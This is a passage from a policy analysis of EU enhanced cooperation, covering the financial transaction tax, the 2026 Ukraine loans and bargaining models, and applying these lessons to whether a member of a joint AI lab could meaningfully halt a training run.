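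Britain challenged the authorisation at the Court of Justice in April 2013, before the eleven had adopted anything. It could not wait for the finished tax, because governments normally have only about two months to challenge an EU act. Britain argued that taxing London banks in this way violated international law and the rights of non-participating states, which Article 327 protects. It also objected to the cost of helping to collect a tax it had refused, which existing EU rules on cooperation between national tax authorities would require it to do.

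The Court dismissed the case, *United Kingdom v Council* (C-209/13), on 30 April 2014 as premature. The judges held that the authorisation only allowed the eleven states to start cooperating. The rules on outside banks were part of the Commission's proposal, which the participating states could still change, and nobody could judge the costs to Britain until those rules were final.

Britain had lost little, because it could still sue over the finished tax. But the eleven had to keep negotiating without knowing whether the tax could lawfully reach as far as they wanted. The Council's Legal Service had advised in September 2013 that it could not. It argued that taxing a bank outside the group merely because its trading partner was inside went beyond what international law allows and interfered with non-participating states' power to tax. The Commission's lawyers disagreed. No court decided the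 question, because the eleven never adopted a tax.

### Eleven states, each with a veto

The outsiders could no longer vote the tax down, but each of the eleven still could.

In May 2014 ten of them announced that they would begin by taxing shares and some derivatives by January 2016 at the latest. They missed that date. They disagreed about which derivatives to tax, how to treat pension funds and government debt, and which country should receive the revenue from a trade that involved several. Estonia left in March 2016 because it expected to collect so little, but each of the ten remaining states still had a veto.

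Some of the participating states had objected to a broad tax, so in December 2019 Olaf Scholz, then Germany's finance minister, proposed a much smaller one of 0.2% on purchases of shares in large companies. It left out derivatives, avoiding the hardest dispute. Austria rejected it because it would burden ordinary savers who bought shares while sparing the speculative trading the tax was originally meant to curb.

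The participating states never used Article 333 to switch to majority voting. Baert reports that in June 2023 the Commission told the other institutions there was "little expectation that any proposal would be agreed in the short term." In October 2025 the Commission said it intended to withdraw the proposal, and it did so a year later.

According to Accountancy Europe (2026), a federation of accountants' associations, tax commissioner Wopke Hoekstra told a parliamentary hearing in early 2026 that withdrawing this and several other tax proposals was pragmatic, because the Council had no realistic prospect of adopting them. He had nevertheless asked his staff to study whether enhanced cooperation could later be used to adopt one of the others, a plan to reduce companies' incentive to finance themselves with debt rather than shares. A group of states pursuing that plan would face the same unanimity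 rule, so its members would need to agree on more from the start than the eleven did, or give up their vetoes.

Meanwhile, at least seven states have taxed financial transactions on their own, the European Parliament found in *A coherent tax framework for the EU’s financial sector* (2026), though their taxes differ in scope, rate and application. They include France, Italy and Spain, all members of the original eleven. A national tax needs neither EU authorisation nor agreement with ten other finance ministers. That option may have weakened the group, since a government that could raise the money at home had less reason to compromise on a common tax.

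### A loan that three states would not pay for

In December 2025 the Commission proposed to lend Ukraine money backed by Russian central bank assets that the EU had frozen. Most of these assets are in Belgium, which feared the legal and financial consequences and wanted the other states to share the risk without limit. The states could not agree on this, so on 18 December their leaders decided that the EU would instead borrow €90 billion on the financial markets and lend it to Ukraine for 2026 and 2027. Ukraine has to repay the loan only after Russia has paid reparations.

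Czechia, Hungary and Slovakia did not want to bear any of the cost, so the leaders chose enhanced cooperation for the loan and promised that using the EU budget as a guarantee would not affect the three countries' financial obligations. Interfax-Ukraine's *Czech Republic, Hungary, and Slovakia not to be involved in implementing EU* quotes the passage from the leaders' conclusions.

On 4 February 2026, ministers agreed on the terms of the Ukraine loan with 24 states taking part, according to the Council of the EU's press release that day, *Council agrees position on legal framework to provide €90 billion in financial*. They set aside €60 billion for weapons and Ukraine's defence industry, and €30 billion for the country's general budget.

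The exemption required extra accounting, because the EU pays the interest for Ukraine from a budget to which all 27 states contribute. Piotr Serafin, the budget commissioner, estimated the interest and other borrowing costs at about €1 billion in 2027 and €3 billion a year from 2028, according to *EU support for Ukraine for 2026-2027*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Peters, Przetacznik and Maes, 2026). Under the EU's rules on budget contributions, the three outsiders get their share of such costs back as an "opt-out adjustment". An outsider that normally supplies 1% of the budget would save about €30 million in a year when the loan costs €3 billion.

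Because two thirds of the money was for military purposes, the loan could have faced two other obstacles. Any state can veto the start of an enhanced cooperation in foreign and security policy, and Article 41 of the Treaty on European Union restricts the use of the EU budget for military operations. The Commission avoided both by using Article 212 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers economic and financial cooperation with countries outside the EU. Peters and colleagues report that legal experts think the military restriction does not apply on this basis. Article 212 also allowed the Council to authorise the loan by qualified majority, so the three states that stayed out could not have stopped it.

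### Five decisions, one of them unanimous

The 24 could adopt the loan themselves, but they needed other legal acts to make it work. The rules for each were different:

| Legal act | Who voted in the Council, and how | Parliament's role | Outcome in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision authorising the enhanced cooperation | All 27, by qualified majority | Consent | Adopted after Parliament's consent on 21 January |
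| Regulation creating the loan | The 24 participating states, by qualified majority | Joint lawmaker | Adopted in February |
| Change to the Ukraine Facility, an existing EU aid programme, so that it could pay out part of the money | All 27, by qualified majority | Joint lawmaker | Adopted in February |
| Change to the EU's seven-year budget rules, so that the budget could guarantee the loan and pay the interest | All 27, unanimously | Consent | Blocked on 23 February, adopted on 23 April |
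| Decision approving Ukraine's spending plan and releasing €45 billion for 2026 | The 24 participating states, all of which voted in favour | None | Adopted on 23 April |

The early steps went quickly. The Commission asked for the authorisation on 23 December, five days after the leaders' meeting, and presented the three draft laws on 14 January. Parliament used its urgent procedure to adopt its position on all three on 11 February, and the loan was law by 24 February. The Council also shortened the usual eight-week period for national parliaments, as its secretariat had requested in the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

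The budget change was the exception because Article 312 requires unanimity for it. When the EU borrows, lenders rely on its "headroom", the gap between what the Union may demand from its members and what it plans to spend. This reserve was meant to cover the loan if Ukraine did not repay. But it belongs to the budget of all 27 states, and the budget's rules did not yet allow the EU to use it for this loan.

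Hungary and Slovakia refused to approve the change on 23 February, although both had agreed to it in December. They refused because they wanted Russian oil, not because of the terms of the loan, which cost them nothing. OSW (2026), a research institute in Warsaw, explains that oil deliveries to the two countries through Ukraine had stopped in late January, after a Russian strike on a pumping station of the Druzhba pipeline at Brody. The Irish Times' *EU provisionally approves €90bn loan to Ukraine and new Moscow sanctions* (2026) reports that Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, accused Ukraine of deliberately delaying the repairs.

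Accounts differ on Slovakia's role. Peters and colleagues say Hungary and Slovakia both blocked the budget change, which either country could have done alone. OSW attributes the veto on the loan to Hungary and mentions Slovakia only as an opponent of new sanctions that were held up at the same time.

### How the block ended

Orbán lost the election on 12 April, and the next day Magyar said Hungary would neither block the loan nor help finance it, according to Gwara Media, a Ukrainian news outlet. Ukraine repaired the pipeline, and on 22 April the operators confirmed that oil was flowing towards Hungary and Slovakia again.

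EU ambassadors started the final vote the same day. They used a written procedure that gave each of the 27 governments 24 hours to object (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). None objected, and the Council adopted the budget change on 23 April.

OSW calls the return of oil supplies the direct reason for Hungary's decision, which fits the timing. But after the election, the veto would have ended within weeks anyway, provided Magyar kept his word.

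The Council had hoped to make the first payment early in the second quarter, but Ukraine's prime minister announced on 25 June that the first €3 billion had arrived, and the Commission promised another €6 billion for drones within days, according to South China Morning Post's *EU releases €3 billion loan for Ukraine’s recovery* (2026). The veto can't account for the whole delay. The Commission proposed releasing the 2026 money only on 1 April, according to the Council of the EU's *Council finalises €90 billion support loan to Ukraine* (2026), and two more months passed between the end of the veto and the payment.

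The 24 states might have guaranteed the loan themselves instead of relying on the EU budget. Member states had given national guarantees in 2020 for a scheme that protected jobs during the pandemic. But the EU could not start lending under that scheme until every state had signed, which took about four months, twice as long as Hungary's veto lasted. Many of the 24 governments would also have needed their parliaments' approval, and some might not have got it.

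A group can proceed alone only with steps that need nothing from the objector. The 24 states had the votes to create a loan and could outvote Hungary on the authorisation and the aid programme, but they could not guarantee the loan from the common budget without Hungary's consent. A joint AI lab could face the same difficulty if the remaining members needed computers or money that they shared with the member calling a halt. The transaction tax failed because the objectors were inside the group, which could not adopt anything without their votes.

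Hungary and Slovakia's promise in December was part of a political agreement between leaders, which did not oblige either government to vote for the budget change in February. The 24 would have been safer if they had secured the unanimous decision before adopting the loan. They face a similar risk from 2028. Peters and colleagues point out that the states have yet to agree on how to handle the loan's interest costs after 2027, and that they must do so in the next seven-year budget, which also requires unanimity.

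### Another €45 billion

By the autumn of 2026 the loan was no longer enough. A Commission official told journalists that the EU had assumed in its calculations that the war would end that year, according to the Bulgarian news site Fakti (2026). The Commission now estimated that Ukraine would be €70 billion short in 2027, including €40 billion for defence.

On 18 November it proposed to lend up to €45 billion more. The Brussels Times' *EU proposes €45b funding boost for Ukraine amidst €70b shortfall in 2027* (2026) gives the split as up to €25 billion for military aid and up to €20 billion for the general budget. Ukraine would again repay the money only once it received reparations. (In late October the Commission had also asked the Council to release €45 billion for 2027, but that was the second half of the existing loan.)

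The legal position is nearly the same as before. A group of 24 can approve the loan, but The Straits Times' *Fractured EU leaves Ukraine hanging as $64b loan talks stall* (2026) reports that the budget guarantee again needs all 27 governments. Four of them have objections:

- Slovakia refuses to take part. Its prime minister, Robert Fico, regards the loan as a gift because he does not believe that Russia will ever pay reparations. He put Slovakia's saving from staying out at about €14 million a year, according to Realitatea's *Prima țară UE care refuză să participe la ajutorul pentru Ucraina*, a Romanian news report.
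- Czechia's prime minister, Andrej Babiš, asks how many more years of payments will follow. He also complains that his country would lose €3.2 billion under the next seven-year budget and wants the money back before he agrees to a loan.
- Hungary has become friendlier to Ukraine under Magyar, but he says that the public finances he inherited are too weak for anything beyond humanitarian aid. A member of parliament from his party left the final decision open in Fakti's *Hungary Links Aid for Ukraine to the State of Its Budget* (2026), saying that it would depend on the terms.
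- Bulgaria, which took part in the first loan, supports the new one but wants to contribute only to the non-military part, with a focus on areas where Ukraine's Bulgarian minority lives.

Nobody has explained how Bulgaria's idea of paying only for the civilian part of the loan would work. The EU would borrow the whole sum in one operation and owe one debt, as The Kyiv Independent's *Why Bulgaria, Czechia, Hungary, and Slovakia are complicating the latest EU push* points out. Fico called the idea a trick. He has a point, since money that one state gives for schools could free another state's money for weapons.

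The national leaders discussed the loan on 26 and 27 November and put off the decision until December. Costa said that 24 states supported the proposal, including Bulgaria, which had a reservation. Fico claimed afterwards that the leaders had recognised enhanced cooperation as the only way to make the loan. That is doubtful, because the Commission had drafted the proposal for all 27 states, and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, still insisted that everyone contribute.

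Merz had gone further and tied Germany's agreement on the next seven-year budget to full participation in the loan. The Straits Times considers this the immediate cause of the summit's failure. Germany would contribute the most to the loan, and support for Ukraine among German voters was falling, so he needed to show that others were paying too. The sums in dispute are small, such as Slovakia's €14 million in a €45 billion loan, but exempting three states invites others to ask for the same, as Bulgaria's request suggests. This time Germany, a member of the willing group, was making it harder for the group to proceed.

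It is also unclear whether the three would block the guarantee. The Straits Times writes that they were able to use their vetoes at the summit, but the Council had not yet voted on the legal texts. UNN's *24 EU countries supported a new €45 billion loan to Ukraine* (2026) reports that Slovakia promised not to stand in the way. Slovakia may not keep that promise, since in February it went back on its agreement to the first guarantee.

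The Commission has also proposed letting countries outside the EU with top credit ratings guarantee up to €5 billion of extra loans, which would not rely on the EU budget's guarantee. That would cover only a small part of what Ukraine needs. EU officials still hoped for a deal on the main loan by mid-December, probably by moving money within the EU budget to satisfy the reluctant states.

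## What the possibility of going ahead does to a veto's bargaining power

How much a government can get for lifting a veto depends on each side's outside option, which is what it would have if the talks failed. Czechia can ask for money in return for agreeing to the second Ukraine loan because the loan's guarantee requires its vote. By 2010, the other states no longer needed Sweden's consent on divorce rules, so Sweden could not make a similar demand.

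### A worked example

Suppose a common measure is worth 100 to the member states together if all take part, and 90 to the rest if one stays out. That state objects, and the others try to win it over with money, exemptions or changes to the text. Assume the two sides share equally whatever a deal adds to their outside options. Real negotiators may divide it differently, but the comparison works for any fixed split.

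Under unanimity, nobody gets anything if the talks fail, so a deal adds the whole 100 and the objector can hold out for 50. If the others may go ahead without the objector, they already have 90, so a deal adds only 10 and the objector gets 5.

This assumes that the group's action does not affect a state outside it. The objector's position changes again if going ahead harms it, or if it benefits without taking part:

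| If the talks fail | The others get | The objector gets | A deal adds | The objector's result with a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can act | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| The others go ahead, with no effect on the objector | 90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| The others go ahead and the objector loses 20 | 90 | −20 | 30 | −5 |
| The others go ahead and the objector gains 8 for free | 90 | 8 | 2 | 9 |

In the third row, the objector accepts a deal that leaves it worse off than if nobody had acted, because staying out would be even worse. In the fourth, it does better than in the second because it can benefit from the measure without joining. If that benefit reached 10, a deal would add nothing and the objector would have no reason to join.

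The group's outside option is worth 90 only if it can act without the objector. In February 2026 the 24 states could adopt the first Ukraine loan but could not guarantee it, so their outside option was much closer to 0 and Hungary's veto kept most of its bargaining power.

The example also assumes that the objecting state wants a better share. Sweden mainly wanted to keep its own divorce law, so it lost little when the others went ahead. A government that wants to stop the others altogether, like a member trying to halt a joint AI lab, loses far more.

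### Why some outsiders join later

An outsider's position can also change after the group has started. Kölliker (2001) argued in *Bringing Together Or Driving Apart the Union* that whether reluctant states eventually join depends on the kind of good the group produces. They are most likely to join when the benefit grows with the number of participants and the group can exclude outsiders from it. His successful examples were the euro, Schengen and the Dublin Convention, which determines which country handles an asylum claim.

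States outside the group are least likely to join later when all the states draw on a common pool, where what one takes is lost to the others. Kölliker's example was tax harmonisation. If a group of states agrees on a higher company tax, a state outside can attract firms by keeping its own tax low. The higher the group sets its tax, the more the outsider gains by staying out.

Philippart similarly distinguishes "club goods", which only participants enjoy, from "public goods", which outsiders enjoy too. With public goods, the only pressure to join comes from the embarrassment of free-riding and the fear of isolation on other issues. He adds that a group's action can push a problem onto its neighbours, as when criminals move their VAT fraud to countries that haven't joined the prosecutor's office. This effect, shown in the third row of the table, gives outsiders a reason to join even if they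 disliked the project.

Harstad (2006), in *Flexible Integration*, put free-riding into a formal model. A state joins a project if

v + n(e − q) > 0,

where v is what taking part is worth to that state by itself and n is the share of members that take part. If every member took part, each would receive an extra benefit e from the others' participation. An outsider receives q where a participant receives e. If outsiders enjoy everything that participants do, e − q is zero, and each state looks only at its own costs. Too few then join, because none of them counts the good it would do the others.

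Harstad compares free choice with a majority vote that binds everyone. Free choice works better when members differ widely and gain little from each other's participation. If outsiders get nothing, free choice is better only when the gap in v between the keenest and the most reluctant member is more than four times e.

The model also supports requiring a minimum number of participants, because a state can't leave the work to others if the project fails without it. Harstad cites the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, whose 55% threshold made Russia's ratification decisive. The EU's minimum of nine has rarely made a single state's participation decisive, since the groups so far began with 11 to 25 members.

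The choice of members can also weaken a group. Bettendorf's *Corporate Tax Consolidation and Enhanced Cooperation in the European Union* estimates the effects of a shared system for taxing multinational companies. It finds that a group of only the countries that would gain reduces the total benefit and may fall apart. Countries with multinational sectors of similar size would find it easier to agree, and would prefer their own group to an EU-wide reform.

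### The price of joining late

*On Enhanced Cooperation* (Bordignon and Brusco, 2003) focuses more on the terms that latecomers face than on free-riding. In its model, three countries have different accounting and tax rules for companies, but two of them have similar rules. A common standard would make cross-border investment cheaper, but at first nobody knows whether the gain will justify the cost of changing the rules. The two similar countries can harmonise early, and the third can join once the gain is clear.

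If all three countries commit at the start to later adopting the average of their original standards, the third country loses nothing by waiting. Without that commitment, the pair has a reason to stay near its own rules and pull the later standard towards them. For example, original standards of 0, 0.2 and 1 have an average of 0.4. If the countries are certain to harmonise later and adapt fully to whatever they adopt first, the model's formulas give a final standard of about 0.36 without the commitment.

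That shift is small because in the model the three can still agree on a new compromise. Under the EU's rules, a latecomer must accept the group's existing law, which in this example would probably be near 0.1.

Bordignon and Brusco conclude that a reluctant country agrees to common action more often when the others don't need its consent to start, because it can't keep things as they are by refusing. It has to choose between joining now, with a say in the standard, and perhaps joining later without one. The Commission had pushed for the Treaty of Nice to remove the veto over launching enhanced cooperation, and the economists suggest that the Commission may have "outsmarted" the governments.

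The result depends on the outsider wanting to join one day, so it hardly applies to a state like Sweden, which saw no need for common divorce rules.

### How the theories fare against three cases

Kölliker published his theory nine years before the first enhanced cooperation, so the later cases are a fair test of it. The table covers the three cases with a record of states joining late. It counts only states that joined after the group had adopted its law.

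| Case | Who benefits | Effect on outsiders | What the theory predicts | Joined late | Still outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divorce law | Couples whose case reaches a participating court | Almost none | Little reason to join | Lithuania, Greece, Estonia | Ten states, including Sweden |
| Unitary patent | Inventors from every country, inside or outside | Their firms must respect the patents when they sell in the group | Some reason to join | Italy | Spain, Croatia |
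| Prosecutor's office | The EU budget, so every state that pays into it | Fraud may move to their territory | Free-riding, unless the fraud does move | Netherlands, Malta, Poland, Sweden, Hungary | Denmark, Ireland |

Divorce law fits the theory best. Of the thirteen states that were outside when the group adopted its rules in 2010, only three have joined since. Gerards and Wessels count divorce law among the projects that have little or no effect on outsiders, so the governments outside have had no pressing reason to reconsider.

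The patent shows the limits of the theory. Spain and Italy objected to the same language rules, lost the same court case and had exporters who faced the same patents abroad. Such similar economic incentives can't explain why Italy joined and Spain did not.

The theorists disagree about the prosecutor's office. Gerards and Wessels saw "a clear danger of free-riding outsiders" in 2019, since a state that stays out still benefits when the office recovers EU money. Philippart's point about fraud moving elsewhere suggests the opposite. Five of the eight states that were outside in 2017 have since joined, which favours Philippart. But Poland and Hungary joined only after elections brought in new governments, and both governments hoped that joining would help their case for frozen EU funds, which has little to do with VAT fraud. The two states still outside both have treaty opt-outs.

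All five latecomers accepted a regulation that the first twenty had written, and Italy accepted the three patent languages. Bordignon and Brusco predicted this disadvantage of waiting.

### When the threat is enough

A group may not have to go ahead without an objector if the prospect alone changes the objector's mind. *Club-in-the-club* (Berglöf, Burkart and colleagues, 2012) models this with an organisation whose results depend on its least active member. Suppose it has ten members, and effort is twice as burdensome for the most reluctant as for the keenest. In the paper's formula, the keenest would like everyone to contribute 10 units and the most reluctant only 5, so under unanimity everyone contributes 5.

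If the keener members can threaten to form an inner club, the reluctant one may agree to contribute more to prevent it. The threat fails when the members differ too much and a split would do the organisation little harm, because the keen members then prefer a smaller club that does more. Berglöf and colleagues also find that majority voting in the whole organisation removes most of the reason to form inner clubs, because the most reluctant member no longer determines how much the others do.

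In the model, the inner club chooses whom to admit. An enhanced cooperation has to stay open to every member state, so a government that keeps blocking despite the threat to go ahead without it can still join afterwards. This should make the threat weaker in the EU than in the model.

Philippart says the "shadow" of enhanced cooperation led reluctant states to accept both the 2002 decision on the European Arrest Warrant, under which EU states hand over suspects to each other, and the 2003 directive on energy taxation. He attributes their agreement to a fear of being left behind, but he doesn't show what the governments were thinking.

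The arrest warrant is an odd example, because in 2002 the Amsterdam rules still applied and any state could veto a group's plan to go ahead. A reluctant government could therefore have blocked the procedure it supposedly feared. It may have feared a separate treaty instead, as with Schengen, or isolation. The energy tax is a more convincing example, since the Treaty of Nice had removed that veto earlier in 2003.

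The six enhanced cooperations are a poor guide to how often the threat of going ahead works. In each of them, the willing states went ahead because some government would not give in. When a government does give in, the result is an ordinary EU law that nobody lists as enhanced cooperation. To find out why a government changed its position, researchers would have to ask the negotiators, who have reasons to describe the change as a compromise.

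### The 28th regime

The latest attempt began on 12 February 2026, when Costa and von der Leyen raised the possibility of enhanced cooperation on the "28th regime", a proposed EU-wide law that companies could choose instead of one of the 27 national ones. They did so after an informal summit at Alden Biesen in Belgium. According to the news agency Report, former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi had urged the leaders that morning to consider a two-speed Europe.

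Philippart reports that the two presidents also mentioned the first phase of a plan to integrate Europe's capital markets, and that leaders were considering enhanced cooperation if there was no agreement by the end of 2026. The threat of going ahead without the states that object suits the company law. Philippart expects participating states to become more attractive to innovative firms, so a state that stayed out could lose start-ups to its neighbours.

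The ministers adopted a common position on the law, now called "EU Inc", on 23 October, with ten weeks to spare, as the Council of the EU's *EU Inc* (2026) announced. Under their text, a company could register online within two days for at most €100, according to The Brussels Times' *EU edges closer to unified corporate rules, but anti-crime safeguards remain key*. The law has not yet been passed, because negotiations with the Parliament can't start until the Parliament has adopted its own position.

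The timing is consistent with the threat having worked, but the terms of the agreement look more like the result of ordinary bargaining. Governments could refuse to register a company on grounds linked to money laundering or other crime. A company would follow the employee participation rules of the country where it has its registered office. The ministers also limited an employee share scheme to firms with up to 750 employees and €150 million in turnover. Matheson's *EU Inc* (2026), a law firm's account, credits the agreement to three compromise texts that Ireland issued between July and October while chairing the Council. It adds that the ministers dropped a planned central register.

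It is also doubtful that any single government had a veto. The Council and the Parliament are to adopt the law jointly, and under that procedure the Council normally votes by majority. If so, a reluctant state could have been outvoted whatever Costa and von der Leyen said in February. The threat may still have encouraged governments to settle quickly, but nothing the governments have published shows that it did.

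### Does going ahead divide the Union?

Critics fear that repeated use of enhanced cooperation would fragment the EU. Bruegel (2018), a Brussels think tank, argued that a fixed core with outer circles would entrench the tensions between them, while a different club for each subject would make the EU's structure unclear and end its cohesion. Bruegel wanted to combine the two around a common base for everyone, including the single market, trade policy and the rule of law.

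Philippart thinks enhanced cooperation avoids both problems because it uses the EU's own institutions and no core group decides who may join. He contrasts it with looser arrangements that overlap like a "spaghetti bowl" when drawn as a diagram, an image he credits to Gerards and Wessels. But their "spaghetti bowl" diagram shows the enhanced cooperations themselves.

The diagram also showed a pattern resembling a core and a periphery. By 2019, the states that had taken part in every case all used the euro, and France and Germany had been in each group from the beginning. Northern, central and eastern states took part less often, and Britain, Denmark, Ireland and Poland took part least. The pattern has since weakened, as Poland, Sweden and Hungary have all joined the prosecutor's office.

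Tekin and Meissner's *Differentiated Integration as a Conscious Policy Choice* finds that political actors consider different levels of participation effective in the long term only in some policy areas.

A second complaint is that the procedure lets the majority put pressure on small states. The models support part of this complaint. In Berglöf and colleagues' model, the reluctant members would prefer that the threat did not exist. In Bordignon and Brusco's, the excluded country loses when it can't secure a promise about later terms. Philippart replies that the nine-state minimum makes large states seek the support of small ones, but this doesn't help a small state that wants to stay out.

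But if members can't form an inner club, the most reluctant one can impose its preference on everyone else, and Berglöf and colleagues regard that as a kind of tyranny too. The states on the losing side have not been especially small. Spain, Italy and Britain all went to court and lost, while Slovakia, with far fewer people, stayed out of the first Ukraine loan and pays nothing towards it.

The Court of Justice raised a third concern in the patent case, that governments might stop looking for compromises if they could go ahead after any failed negotiation. In the worked example, an objector who stands to get 5 instead of 50 has more reason to settle, but the others have less reason to make concessions because they would gain only 10 from a deal instead of 100. The models focus on the objector's incentive to settle. Which effect is stronger in practice probably depends on how much the willing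 states lose by leaving someone out.

The evidence is mixed on whether the possibility of going ahead weakens a veto. The Commission gave up on unanimity over the patent's languages within six months, but governments spent years looking for a prosecutor's office that everyone could accept. In November 2026 Germany insisted that all 27 states pay for the second Ukraine loan, which shows that a willing state may not want to excuse the others from paying.

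## What a right to halt training protects, and what is left of it if others continue

Most governments that blocked an EU measure could still keep what they wanted after the others went ahead without them. Whether a member that uses a right to halt training at a joint AI lab could do the same depends on why it uses that right.

### Five reasons to call a halt

| Why a member calls a halt | An EU objector with a similar reason | What the member keeps if the others continue |
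|---|---|---|
| It thinks the work is wrong and wants no part in it | Sweden, which did not want its courts to apply foreign divorce law | Nearly everything, since its own people and money are out |
| It does not want to pay | Slovakia, which stayed out of the first Ukraine loan | Its future contributions, but not what it has already spent |
| It does not want to be bound by the group's decisions | Hungary under Orbán, which refused to let EU prosecutors act on its territory | Control over its own institutions |
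| It wants a concession on something else | Hungary again, which held up the Ukraine loan over Russian oil | Very little, unless the others need something from it |
| It fears harm that would reach it wherever the lab builds the system | Britain, which feared that the transaction tax would fall on London banks | Some delay at best |

Britain's fear about the tax is the closest match to a worry about dangerous AI, because the harm would have come from something other states did without Britain. But Britain could have challenged the tax in court once it was adopted, and if it had won, the banks could have got their money back, whereas no court could undo a worldwide AI accident.

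A state's refusal can also have more than one possible explanation. Hungary's old government and its opponents, for example, disagreed about why the country had stayed out of the European Public Prosecutor's Office. The other members of a joint lab could find it just as hard to tell why one of them had called a halt.

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose merging a leading American lab with a leading Chinese one. Both governments would get the resulting AI systems and roughly equal computing power to run them. Goldstein and Salib expect this lab to handle the risk of losing control of AI more responsibly than two rivals, who would each worry that caution meant falling behind. They don't discuss what should happen if one government wants to stop a training run and the other wants to finish it.

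### From a right to stop to a right to abstain

A founding treaty could settle that question with a continuation clause, a rule that lets the remaining members carry on after a halt. The EU cases suggest an argument against relying on a halt right that comes with such a clause. It is an analogy, and Goldstein and Salib do not make it themselves:

1. Going ahead without an objector is acceptable if staying out protects most of what the objector wanted.
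2. Staying out does this when the harm would come from taking part, as it would have for Sweden's courts.
3. A member that halts training because it fears a worldwide accident expects the harm to come from the system itself, whoever finishes it.
4. If the others may finish the system, staying out does not protect that member.
5. A continuation clause therefore turns its halt right into a right to abstain.

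The halting member would be in the same position as an EU government that abstains under unanimity.

The first premise is open to dispute, because there are other ways to justify enhanced cooperation. Every state agreed to the treaties that contain it, a large majority normally has to authorise it, and outsiders can join later. A lab's founding treaty could meet the same conditions, and a member that had signed it could hardly call it unfair if the others continued. But a fair procedure does not make the AI system safer, so the member that called the halt would still face the danger.

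The third premise depends on the kind of accident. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks that a single superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people) with the wrong aims could cause human extinction. On that view, no country is safe if any country builds one. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is more optimistic and argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the right choices can make the risks "very small".

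A member does not have to choose between these views before calling a halt, as long as it thinks the next run is too dangerous and the danger would cross borders. If the member is mainly worried about jobs at home, the third premise fails, because it could leave the lab and restrict the system's use on its own territory, which would at least partly protect it.

### A 5% risk after the member has left

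Suppose ten governments run a lab, and one of them believes that the next training run has a 5% chance of causing a disaster in every country. The risk it faces after calling a halt is the chance that the others finish the run, multiplied by the chance of disaster if they do. The figures below are invented to show how that risk could change:

| What the other nine do | Chance that they finish | Chance of disaster if they finish | Risk to the member |
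|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0% | – | 0% |
| Finish as planned | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Finish later and use the extra time for safety tests | 100% | 4% | 4% |
| Take the warning seriously, and either give up or add safety tests | 50% | 4% | 2% |
| Hurry to make up for lost time | 100% | 6% | 6% |

The third row could apply if the member withdrew its resources. If it had supplied a fifth of the lab's computing power, a 100-day training run would take 125 days. The extra 25 days would help only if researchers used them to find and fix faults, or if some of the nine changed their minds.

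The last row shows that leaving can make things worse. The others might rush, or the departing member might take some of the best safety researchers with it. The departing member would probably also lose its vote and its access to the lab's test results. If it could have cut the risk to 4% by staying and pressing for more tests, that would have been better than calling a halt that left the risk at 5%. A member that understands this may keep quiet, so a continuation clause could discourage warnings as well as let the others ignore them.

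### The case for letting the others continue

The other nine might have good reasons to carry on, starting with the danger of false alarms. Suppose each of the ten governments has a 5% chance of wrongly judging a safe run to be dangerous. If their mistakes are independent and any one of them can stop the lab, about 40% of safe runs will stop unnecessarily (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). Governments looking at the same test results would often make the same mistakes, which would lower the figure, but frequent false alarms could still cripple a lab.

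Most mistaken halts only delay training, while a mistaken decision to continue could kill people. That is a strong reason to stop first and investigate afterwards. But a long delay could also lead to deaths if Amodei is right in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. The risk of false alarms therefore justifies a time limit on halts and a review of the evidence, but not letting the other states finish the run during the review.

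Another worry is that members would use halts as leverage, as Hungary did with the Ukraine loan. A government might stop a run to get more computing time for its own researchers, or a trade deal. Under a continuation clause, an objector could demand much less, because the others could continue without it. But the clause would weaken a member that objects out of fear just as much as one seeking concessions, because both depend on the others needing their consent.

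The lab could instead require evidence of danger, ask independent experts to examine it, and forbid unrelated concessions in return for lifting a halt. These rules would stop some of the abuse, but a determined government could still present a trade demand as a safety concern, particularly when experts disagree about the risk.

Whether or not a halt is binding, some governments decide for others. Critics could also object that a binding halt lets one government, perhaps of a small country, deny all the rest the system's benefits, but if the halt is not binding, the rest can expose that government to the system's dangers. Requiring three governments to call a halt would address the objection to one government deciding for all, but it would not protect those three if the other seven could continue training.

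The benefits that the other states would lose from a halt also matter. Goldstein and Salib call giving up advanced AI a "nonstarter" because countries would miss out on new medicines, scientific discoveries and a great deal of wealth. Few governments would join a lab that one member could shut down for good.

Members that cannot continue training inside the lab may also leave and build the system elsewhere. Goldstein and Salib want the joint lab to be the best in the world, so that both countries know they are at the frontier as long as they can use its models. During a long halt, the lab would gradually lose that position, and its members would have less reason to stay.

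A treaty could make leaving harder. The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes an international halt under which a country that withdraws has 12 months to help neutralise its large computing clusters and anything else it could use to build superintelligence. Powerful governments may refuse such terms, or break them later. This objection is the hardest to answer, because a halt right cannot stop a government that is able and willing to build the system on its own.

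The last problem is that rivals outside the lab may continue. Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong, Roger Dearnaley made the same argument with hypothetical numbers. If things have an 80% chance of going well when a careful developer builds the system quickly, but only 60% when someone else does, then stopping alone is a bad bet for the careful developer.

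On those numbers, the risk is 20% if the careful developer carries on and 40% if a rival takes its place. Stopping is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of being replaced is less than half, assuming nobody makes good use of the time gained. For a short halt, that chance depends on how far behind the rivals are. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think a pause in the United States alone may be enough in the short term if the American lead is large, but that China would also have to pause if the lead is small.

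Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If so, a joint lab without China could probably halt training for several weeks without losing its lead, but not for several years. A lab that included both countries would face much less risk of being overtaken by rivals.

### Two pauses in 2026

AI companies have recently paused some of their training while their rivals continued. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace of development in September 2026.

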